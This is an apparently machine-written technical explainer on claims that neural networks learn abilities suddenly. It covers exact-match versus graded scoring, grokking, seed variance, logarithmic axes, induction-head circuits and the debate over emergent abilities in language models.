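# How to Tell Whether a Neural Network Learned Something Suddenly: Graded Scores, Repeated Seeds and Circuit Identification

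## What a claim of sudden learning says, and what else can make a curve jump

A program trains a neural network by making small corrections many thousands of times. Each time, it feeds the network examples, measures the error, and adjusts the network's weights (the internal numbers, also called parameters, that determine its output) to reduce the error slightly. When researchers plot a network's score on a task against the amount of training or the number of parameters, the curve often rises gradually, as one would expect. On some tasks, it stays flat for a long stretch, then rises steeply. Many researchers have taken such curves as a sign that networks learn some things suddenly.

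The standard example is addition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI tested GPT-3, a family of eight language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Each model saw some solved examples, then answered 2,000 random three-digit additions and earned credit only for exact answers. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy was under 1% for every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Memorisation does not explain the last figure. OpenAI's researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 problems in the training text, and the wrong answers often came from forgetting to carry a digit, which is a mistake in calculating.

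The largest model can add, more or less, and the small ones cannot. The way the networks work may have changed somewhere above 13 billion parameters. The scoring rule, the choice of model sizes or the way the axis is drawn could also have produced much of the curve's shape.

### What researchers measure

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The per-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct token:

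$$\ell = -\log p$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Training lowers the average loss over a huge body of text. That average falls so regularly as models grow that researchers can fit a simple formula to it, called a scaling law.

The addition curve plots accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Accuracy is a pass/fail score because each answer counts as 1 or 0, however close the model came. Loss and probability are graded scores, which change whenever the model's probabilities change.

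Most language models are transformers, which are built around components called attention heads. At each token, an attention head selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The most studied example involves the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If "A B" has appeared in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability that "B" comes next.

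A jump is a steep change in a plotted score, whatever its cause. An internal transition is a change in how the network computes its answers that happens within a short stretch of training or a narrow range of model sizes. Anyone who cites a curve to claim that a network learned something suddenly is inferring an internal transition from a jump, and that inference needs its own evidence.

### Two horizontal axes

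Researchers report jumps along two axes. One is time within a single training run, counted in steps, each of which is one update to the weights. To draw this curve, researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and test each one. The best-known jump along this axis is grokking, a sharp rise in test accuracy long after accuracy on the training examples has become nearly perfect. The other axis is model size. Each point on these curves, including the addition curve, is a separate network at the end of its own training run.

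A jump across model sizes is easy to confuse with a jump across training steps because the plots look alike. But a curve across model sizes joins separate networks. The 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 each started from their own random weights, so a jump between them did not happen at any moment in training. A jump across training steps does at least happen within a single network.

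Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied how performance on one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, changed both during training and with model size. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models with many saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the initial weights. In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then leapt between one checkpoint and the next. The success rate rose with model size. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

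Scores can also jump from one model size to the next without jumping during any training run. Suppose every network learned addition gradually, and larger ones learned it faster. A pass/fail test at the end of training could then show one size failing and the next passing. Evidence about how scores change with model size therefore doesn't establish how they change during training, or the reverse, so each has to be checked separately.

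Some researchers put the average loss on the horizontal axis, so that a small model late in training and a large model early in training can appear at the same point on it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps at particular values of that loss, even under graded scores. Plotting against loss is useful for comparing models of different sizes, but it combines the effects of model size and training time, so it cannot replace a close look at either.

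### The 2022 definition

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the phrase "emergent abilities" its current meaning in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it but it is "not present in smaller models", and they add that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a plot, the score stays near chance up to some critical scale and then climbs well above chance. One of the dozens of cases they survey is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Google's PaLM at 62 billion parameters scored no better than chance, but PaLM at 540 billion scored clearly above it.

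Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, split the idea of emergence into two properties. Sharpness means the ability seems to go from absent to present at once. Unpredictability means nobody can foresee the scale at which this happens. A sharp curve can still be predictable if some other quantity shows in advance where the rise will come, and a gentle curve can start to rise at a point nobody expected.

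The critical scale for an ability also varies between model families. Wei and colleagues point to 14 tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beats chance while two larger models, LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion, perform close to chance. Better training data or differences in design may explain this.

The definition does not refer to the inside of a network, and some critics regard that as its main fault. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) favour a stricter standard from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, under which emergence requires an identified internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. By that standard, an abrupt accuracy curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. The dispute over whether emergent abilities are "real" is therefore partly about whether the claim is that scores rose in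 a way nobody could extrapolate or that the network reorganised itself.

### Six explanations for one curve

**A threshold in the score.** Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* gives the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises sharply. Exact-match scoring of a sum sets a similar threshold, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that most reported emergent abilities are products of such scores. Consistent with this, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already found that the loss on the correct answer to arithmetic problems fell smoothly as models grew.

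**Too few test questions.** The lowest nonzero score on a test of 2,000 questions is 0.05%. A model that truly solves one addition in 10,000 has about an 82% chance of scoring exactly zero, so a family of small models could improve tenfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, and the plot would most likely show a flat line. A small test can therefore produce the flat part of a curve, but it explains little of the steep part here, because the sampling error on a score of 8% with 2,000 questions is only about 0.6 percentage points.

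**Widely spaced measurements can make a gradual change look sudden.** There is no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a 13-fold gap. The published points fit both a jump in accuracy at 50 billion parameters and a steady rise across the gap. The same problem arises with checkpoints within a training run. After the first 512 steps, the Pythia checkpoints are up to 1,000 steps apart in runs of 143,000 steps. A change between two of them is quick relative to the whole run, but we can't tell from the checkpoints whether it took ten steps or nine hundred.

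In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei grants that testing closely enough spaced model sizes would probably give a smooth curve. Wei argues that the flat stretch would still be flat, and that extrapolating from it would still fail to predict the rise. That seems right, but it defends the claim that the rise is unpredictable while conceding much of the claim that it is sharp.

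**A logarithmic axis.** Plots of model size usually give equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 billion parameters is as wide as the step from 10 to 100 billion. On such an axis, even a straight-line relationship looks flat at first and then steep. In the addition results, GPT-3 scored 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. A straight line from zero to the 80% score passes through about 6% at 13 billion. Three points are far too few to establish a straight line, but they show how much of the "hockey stick" comes from the axis. Wei replies that another arithmetic test still shows a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters on an ordinary axis, and that a logarithmic axis suits developers, who enlarge models by multiples.

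If the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) suddenly began to take longer steps, gradual learning would be squeezed into fewer steps and could look sudden. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tested this for a jump in grammatical ability by replacing the step count with the overall magnitude of the weights, their distance from the starting point, and the length of the path they had travelled. The jump remained with all three measures.

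**Chance differences between runs** can make a curve jump. Training a large model is expensive, so a curve of score against model size normally has one run per size, and a lucky seed at one size or an unlucky one at the size below can create a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that different seeds can give smooth or abrupt curves on the same task when the results are bimodal, with separate clusters of failed and successful runs. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports behaviours that swing back and forth within a training run, even under probability scores, so a researcher who stops at the top of a swing will see a jump. It also reports that results on ten common datasets stay stable.

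*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) notes that averaging different curves over learners or skills can create an artificial plateau. A score that combines a skill the network learns early with one it learns late will rise, pause and rise again, but the pause may not correspond to any stage in learning either skill.

**An internal transition.** Sometimes the network itself does change suddenly. This is plausible as model size increases, because, as Wei and colleagues remark, a task that needs a certain number of consecutive reasoning steps may need a network with at least that many layers. There is direct evidence of such changes during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internals, describes how induction heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training in one set of models, and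 how the models' use of earlier context improves sharply in the same window. Beyond this match in timing, Baherwani and colleagues imposed attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump on the checkpoint just before it, and recovered most of the missing performance.

### Several causes at once

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same curve. The addition curve has a pass/fail score, a gap in model sizes, a logarithmic axis and one model per size, but the largest model could still add by a method the smaller ones lack. Finding one artefact therefore does not rule out an internal transition.

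A graded score can improve smoothly even when what the network is doing changes. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 models of different sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest models gave no significant probability to the right answers. Larger ones put most of their probability on George Washington for both questions, and only still larger ones answered both correctly. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size, although the mid-sized models made a different kind of mistake from the small ones.

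Behaviour and internal structure can also change at different times. In grokking on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), the circuit that solves the general problem grows gradually while test accuracy is still flat. Accuracy jumps only once that circuit dominates the memorised answers. Researchers track the hidden growth with progress measures, which are quantities that change before the visible jump and are tied to its cause. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which many attention heads slowly take on induction-like behaviour and their combined effect is abrupt, even though no single head changes suddenly.

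### Why the cause matters for forecasts

Ganguli and colleagues raised the concern in 2022 that if harmless abilities such as addition can appear abruptly with scale, harmful ones may too, and developers would find them hard to anticipate. A developer who finds no dangerous ability in a small model, or in an early checkpoint of a large one, would like to infer that the finished model has none either. Barez and colleagues warn that abrupt changes weaken this inference.

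How well a jump can be forecast depends on its cause. If a threshold in the score produced the jump, a graded score on small models might have given warning, although Wei had seen no substantial evidence that such scores could predict pass/fail results in larger ones. If the outcome depends on the random seed, we can forecast only a probability of success. If a circuit forms before the ability shows, monitoring the network's internals could give some early warning. But according to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations of this are retrospective. Researchers studied the finished mechanism first, then searched the saved checkpoints for its early signs.

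## How pass/fail scoring produces jumps from smooth improvement

Exact-match scoring can turn steady improvement into a steep curve by arithmetic alone. Schaeffer and colleagues set out that arithmetic in 2023 and built on it the best-known case against emergent abilities. They assume that the per-token loss on a task falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration they let it follow a power law, the usual form of a scaling law:

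$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-a}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $c$ is the size at which the loss equals 1, and $a$ is a positive number that sets how fast the loss falls. The probability of getting one token right is then

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

An exact-match score gives credit only if all $L$ tokens of the answer are right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, the probabilities multiply:

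$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^L = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

All three quantities change smoothly with $N$. Suppose four models of increasing size have per-token probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and each answer is five tokens long.

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of five | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 3.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
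| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

The expected number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step, while exact-match accuracy rises by 0.03, then 0.14, then 0.42. Someone who had tested only the two smaller models would have little reason to expect the largest to answer most questions correctly.

A short test makes the curve look even more abrupt. The smallest model gets all five tokens right about once in 400 questions, so on a test of 100 questions it has a 78% chance of scoring zero. It would then look completely incapable, although it gets nearly a third of the individual tokens right. On a test of 2,000 questions, the chance of scoring zero is below 1%.

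The formula also explains why accuracy tends to jump on long answers but not on short ones. When model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, changing $L$ shifts the accuracy curve sideways without changing its shape. To reach the same accuracy on a five-token answer as on a one-token answer, a model must be $5^{1/a}$ times as large. In principle, the curve for a one-digit answer also has a flat stretch, but most of it lies below the 10% that random guessing would score, so tests don't show it. With five digits, the flat stretch falls among the model sizes that people test.

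### Fitting the addition curve

GPT-3's results on three-digit addition fit this account surprisingly well, since one smooth power law is enough to match them. The implied loss on the whole answer, which is the negative logarithm of accuracy, is 2.5 at 13 billion parameters (8% accuracy) and 0.22 at 175 billion (80%). A power law through those two points has an exponent $a$ of about 0.93. Extended down to 6 billion parameters, it gives an accuracy of about 0.5%, in line with the reported scores of under 1%.

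This is a weak test, because many steep curves would pass through two points and stay under a ceiling. The exponent of 0.93 means that the loss on addition falls almost in inverse proportion to model size, far faster than the average loss on ordinary text. The formula shows how a fast fall in loss produces a jump in accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the loss on addition falls so fast in this range of sizes. The reason could be that the larger models calculate differently.

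### The independence assumption

Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, and in an appendix that the error rate per token is not constant. They defend the formula as an approximation that reproduces the general shape of published curves.

If a model samples its answer to a question token by token, the probability that it produces the correct answer is exactly the product of each correct token's probability given the correct tokens before it. Using one average $p$ for every token of every question makes the result an approximation.

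The formula's error can be large. Suppose a model answers half of all sums perfectly and gets every token wrong on the rest. Its average per-token probability is 0.5, so the formula predicts 3% exact matches, but the true figure is 50%. When mistakes cluster this completely, exact-match accuracy equals the per-token probability and the scoring rule adds no steepness. The formula predicts too many exact matches when one token is much harder than the others, as a digit that depends on a carry might be. With four tokens at probability 1 and one at 0.05, the average is 0.81 and the formula predicts 35%, but the true figure is 5%. How much of a jump comes from the scoring rule therefore depends on how a model's mistakes are spread, which researchers have to measure for each task.

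### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice accuracy can jump even when the answer is a single token, because the score depends only on which option has the highest probability. If a question has two options and the probability of the correct one rises from 0.35 to 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 across four models, the pass/fail scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. One graded alternative is the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. Across the same four models, it falls steadily from 0.42 to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12.

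A real test averages over many questions, which weakens the effect. The average rises gradually unless many questions flip from wrong to right at about the same model size. It doesn't follow from the argument that questions will generally flip together, although this is plausible for a test made of nearly identical questions.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on arithmetic, using the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's public interface, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. The researchers then scored the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then rose sharply as model size increased. The other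 score, token edit distance, is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, and it improved gradually. When the researchers generated more test questions, every model scored above chance even on exact match.

They also found that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as $p^L$ predicts, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. This is the most informative of the arithmetic results, because the idea of a sudden new ability doesn't predict that pattern.

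Berti and colleagues find the evidence for smoothness less convincing. Several of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and the paper they criticize offers no error bounds or statistical test for its claim that the model matches the data. The plot with extra test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. They also object to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic, because for 4237 + 5487 = 9724, the answer 2724 is only one edit from correct but is off by 7,000.

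A model that has only learned to write answers of the right length, or to guess the first digit, will score better on edit distance without being any closer to a method for adding. A smooth curve of partial credit therefore doesn't show that the model learned addition smoothly. Smooth improvement is also as hard to establish as a sudden jump when there are only four model sizes and the largest is 26 times the size of the next.

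The second test covered BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Schaeffer and colleagues used a numerical index of how abruptly a curve rises and found possible emergent abilities under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, jumps appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

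The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two scores. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in part that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, so a jump could also have appeared under the other scores. They also raise the problem that, among so many curves, a few would jump by chance. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give some 88,000 curves, though the paper puts the total at a million, which is too high.

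Schaeffer and colleagues made a more direct check with LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored the outputs with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count three such tasks. Outside researchers had no access to PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, which had supplied many of the claimed cases, so they could not rescore those models' outputs.

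For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce jumps deliberately in image models, where no one had reported emergent abilities. They trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of small photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new score, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For suitable cutoffs, this score stayed flat and then rose sharply. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily when scored on one image at a time but seemed to leap when they had to get a whole sequence right. A small image network behaved the same way on handwritten digits. These experiments establish that a scoring rule alone can create a convincing jump, but they provide little evidence about how many of the published jumps in language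 models arose that way.

### The same effect within a training run

A cutoff on the error can also produce grokking. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) demonstrated this in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. A fixed "teacher" model with random weights supplies the correct outputs, and a "student" model of the same form is trained on $n$ examples to match them. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers. The setup is simple enough that a formula gives the loss at every moment of training.

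The student outputs a number that is never exactly right, so Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Over random inputs, the student's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance equal to the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (here the average squared error). The share of errors within the tolerance is then

$$\text{accuracy} = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2\mathcal{L}}}\right)$$

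where erf is the standard function for areas under a bell curve. When the loss is 100 times the tolerance, accuracy is 8%. At 10 times it is 25%, when the two are equal it is 68%, and at a tenth of the tolerance it is 99.8%. If the loss falls tenfold in each equal stretch of training, accuracy creeps, climbs steeply and levels off, while the loss keeps falling at the same relative rate.

Grokking also requires a delay between training accuracy and test accuracy. Both reach 95% when the corresponding loss falls to $\varepsilon/4$, but the training loss gets there first, because each update corrects errors on the training examples, and these represent some directions in the input space poorly. Let $\lambda = d/n$ be the ratio of input numbers to training examples, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If $\lambda$ is below 1, both losses eventually shrink at the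 same exponential rate, $4\eta(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2$ per step, while the test loss stays larger than the training loss by a factor of $1/(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2$. The delay is the time the test loss needs to make up that factor, which is the factor's logarithm divided by the rate:

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\log\frac{1}{(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2}}{4\eta(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2} = \frac{\log\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{\lambda}}}{2\eta(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2}$$

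This holds for very small tolerances. With a learning rate of 0.01 and ten training examples per input number ($\lambda = 0.1$), the delay is about 41 steps. With only slightly more examples than input numbers ($\lambda = 0.9$), the test loss ends up about 380 times the training loss, and the delay is about 56,000 steps. When $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the test loss never reaches zero, because the examples leave some weights undetermined.

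Levi and colleagues simulated students with 1,000 input numbers, and the loss and accuracy curves matched the theory with no fitted constants. A plot of accuracy shows the full grokking pattern, but the student has been approaching the teacher all along, and nothing special happens to the loss as it passes $\varepsilon/4$. Levi and colleagues call the jump "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". A different tolerance would put the rise at a different time.

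Levi and colleagues obtained similar curves in small two-layer networks, including one with a nonlinear layer, but they note that their model is unusual in making accuracy an explicit function of the loss. Other simple models of grokking show delays with different causes. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) analysed a classifier whose inputs contain one faint but perfectly reliable feature among hundreds of irrelevant ones. The model quickly fits the training examples by exploiting chance correlations in the irrelevant features, while its weight on the reliable feature grows much more slowly, along an S-shaped curve. Test accuracy depends on the ratio between that weight and the combined size of the weights on the irrelevant features, so its late rise reflects late learning of the reliable feature.

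Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, found that the same training run can show a long delay on one test set and no such delay on another. They trained a linear classifier, which divides two classes with a straight boundary. On ordinary test points, it reached full accuracy within about 100 passes through the data. On points very close to the true boundary, accuracy rose, fell and recovered only after about 100,000 passes, because the learned boundary drifted away from the correct position and slowly returned. They do not regard this as grokking in its usual form.

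The linear student shows that a threshold alone can produce a curve shaped like grokking, but in modular addition a circuit grows unseen during training, so a threshold doesn't fully explain every such curve.

### From the score back to the network

In both the derivation and the linear student, smooth improvement produces a jump in the pass/fail score. Such a jump is therefore not evidence of an internal transition. The formula $p^L$ doesn't rule out a transition either, because it depends only on the per-token probability and not on how the network arrives at it. The network could have switched from guessing to a proper method of carrying digits between the second and third models in the worked example, and the table would look the same.

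In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues are careful to say that language models may well have emergent abilities and that they are disputing some of the earlier claims. They also discuss a rival account in which the power law itself bends at certain sizes, and accept that both accounts could be true of different abilities. Schaeffer was bolder in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying of artificial general intelligence that "we should be able to see it coming".

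The argument doesn't support that much confidence. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the paper gives no way to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Even if a developer forecasts per-token probability well, the multiplication that creates the jump also magnifies small errors. If the developer predicts 0.8 for the next model and the true figure is 0.9, the predicted chance of getting five tokens right in a row is 33%, but the actual chance is 59%.

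Some claimed cases also remain unexplained. Berti and colleagues list four tasks on which scores jumped even with partial credit: arithmetic with an altered rule, questions about the periodic table, translation from French to English, and transcription into the phonetic alphabet. The translation case is weaker than it looks, at least where the evidence is BLEU, a score based on runs of words that the output shares with a reference translation. The appendix to Schaeffer and colleagues' paper shows that BLEU has a sharp threshold even though it gives partial credit. It multiplies together the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a sentence with no matching run of four gets zero however good the rest is.

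Wu and Lo (2025) offer a different explanation for flat stretches in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They sorted questions by difficulty and found that as models grow, performance on hard questions first worsens and then improves, while performance on easy questions improves, worsens, and then improves again. The opposing trends cancel in the average, which stays flat until performance on the easy questions begins its final improvement. If they are right, performance changes considerably during some flat stretches, rather than improving steadily as Schaeffer and colleagues assume.

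### Many models at once

Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) kept ordinary accuracy scores and looked at far more models. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* covers 1,186 models, from 10 million to 180 billion parameters, using their scores on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by Hugging Face. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted a flexible curve of score against size, adjusting for model architecture. They report that the curves have no flat initial stage and that abilities therefore do not appear suddenly. But they also report that scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not start to rise until about 1.3 billion parameters. Above roughly 7 billion, several curves became erratic. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the largest models scored lower than the smallest. The researchers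 conclude that their results do not refute emergence altogether.

In a 2025 follow-up described by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang added results from 4,569 models on six harder benchmarks and again found no sharp transition on any of them.

These samples are large but poorly suited to the question. The critical size differs between model families, so a curve fitted to many families together would slope gently even if performance jumped in each one. The fitting method is also designed to favour smooth curves. And the 1,186 models are far from independent, because 54% share the Llama architecture and 63% are fine-tuned, meaning they are existing models that were trained further on a narrower set of examples.

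Differences in training can greatly affect test scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) first tested 56 models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. For the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each kind of test, and the gap shrank to about half a point on both. The newer models had apparently scored higher because they had more practice with those kinds of questions.

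Practice also made the jump begin at a lower amount of training computation. Without it, the older models stayed near chance on MMLU up to about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, roughly the amount used to train the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, accuracy began to rise at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, the amount for Pythia's 410-million-parameter model. A straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of training operations then accounted for 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%.

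The jump on MMLU persisted under the Brier score, so the scoring rule cannot fully explain it. The question format explains much of the jump. MMLU normally lists four options and asks for the letter of the right one. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer, accuracy rose more smoothly with scale, and the newer models' advantage nearly disappeared. Much of the flat stretch on the standard test came from smaller models' trouble with picking a letter, so their scores there are little evidence of whether they had learned the facts.

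## Scoring by probability and loss, and where graded scores mislead

Researchers usually check whether a jump comes from the scoring rule by using a graded score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, lists this first among the checks to make before claiming emergence, ahead of varying the prompts and looking for progress measures inside the network. But there are several graded scores, and on the same question one can improve while another gets worse.

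### Five scores for one question

Suppose a question lists several options. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gives to option $i$, out of everything it could write next, and let $c$ be the correct option. The simplest graded scores are the probability $q_c$ and the loss $-\log q_c$, which both ignore the wrong options. Renormalising the probability over the listed options removes whatever the model gave to other text:

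$$r_c = \frac{q_c}{\sum_i q_i}$$

The margin compares the correct option with the best wrong one:

$$m = \log q_c - \max_{i \neq c} \log q_i$$

It is above zero exactly when the model picks the correct option, so it is the closest graded counterpart of accuracy. The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the options:

$$B = \sum_i (y_i - r_i)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and a lower $B$ is better. With two options, $B$ is twice the squared difference used in the earlier two-option example.

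Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question is A. At an early checkpoint, the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.10, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, and the remaining 0.75 goes to text that is not one of the options. At a later checkpoint, the four probabilities are 0.32, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.03.

| Score | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the correct answer | 2.30 | 1.14 | better |
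| Probability of the correct answer | 0.10 | 0.32 | better |
| Renormalised probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | none |
| Margin over the best wrong option | 0.51 | −0.22 | worse |
| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.62 | worse |
| Pass/fail | 1 | 0 | worse |

Between the two checkpoints, the model learned to reply with one of the options, but it also began to favour a tempting wrong answer. The loss and the raw probability mostly reflect the first change, while the margin and the Brier score reflect the second.

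Open-ended answers have no listed options, so they can only be scored by probability or loss. The probability of a long answer can jump, like exact match, because it is a product over tokens. The loss is safer because it adds up over tokens.

Multiple-choice scores also depend on whether the test uses the lettered format or the cloze format, in which the tester compares the probabilities of the answer texts without showing the model the options. Long answers have low probabilities because they contain more tokens, so testers often divide an answer's log-probability by its length, or compare it with the log-probability of the same answer without the question.

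In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With 25 solved examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B scored about 53% in the cloze format and 54% in the lettered format. Llama 2 13B scored 59% and 68%, and Llama 3 8B scored 60% and 79%. Seeing the options helped the two stronger models a lot but barely helped the weakest, so a curve through the three models' scores is much steeper in the lettered format.

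### How probability moves among the wrong options

The loss on the correct answer tends to improve smoothly even where accuracy does not. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the step in the calculation of accuracy where the smoothness disappears. They scored models and checkpoints from five families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute.

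On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Renormalising over the listed options reduced that share to about 40%. Using the Brier score then made little further difference, while using accuracy lowered the correlations further. Much of the loss of correlation therefore happens before answers are marked right or wrong. This qualifies the 2023 argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who used the Brier score to make jumps disappear. The Brier score may remove a jump, but it doesn't restore the regularity of the loss.

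Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If a model gives 0.4 to the correct option out of four, it is right if the other three share the rest equally, and wrong if one of them gets 0.5. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probability on wrong options usually rises with computation too, but that it can vary by orders of magnitude between cases with the same probability on the correct one. These variations don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between wrong options affects accuracy only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. To forecast accuracy, a developer would have to forecast the probability of every option on every question, and it is unclear whether anyone can.

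Part of the regularity in the log-probability may have little to do with answering the questions. Suppose a question is too hard for every model in a family. The larger models will still be better at predicting what an answer to a science question looks like, so the probability of all four options can rise steadily. The correct option's probability, renormalised over the four, will fluctuate around 0.25 because the models aren't getting better at choosing between them.

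Xia and colleagues (2023) found that the loss on correct options improved smoothly on almost all the BIG-Bench tasks they tested, and took this as evidence against emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues reply that this loss is the wrong score for a multiple-choice test, because the loss on the wrong options was also falling. In Xia and colleagues' data, the losses on correct and wrong options diverged only near the end of training.

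### A threshold that survives graded scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues offer evidence for emergence by plotting test scores against pre-training loss, the average per-token loss on the training text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and ran 12 tests on each. Checkpoints with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of model size.

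On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar Chinese exam), GSM8K (math problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and none clearly rose above chance on any of the four.

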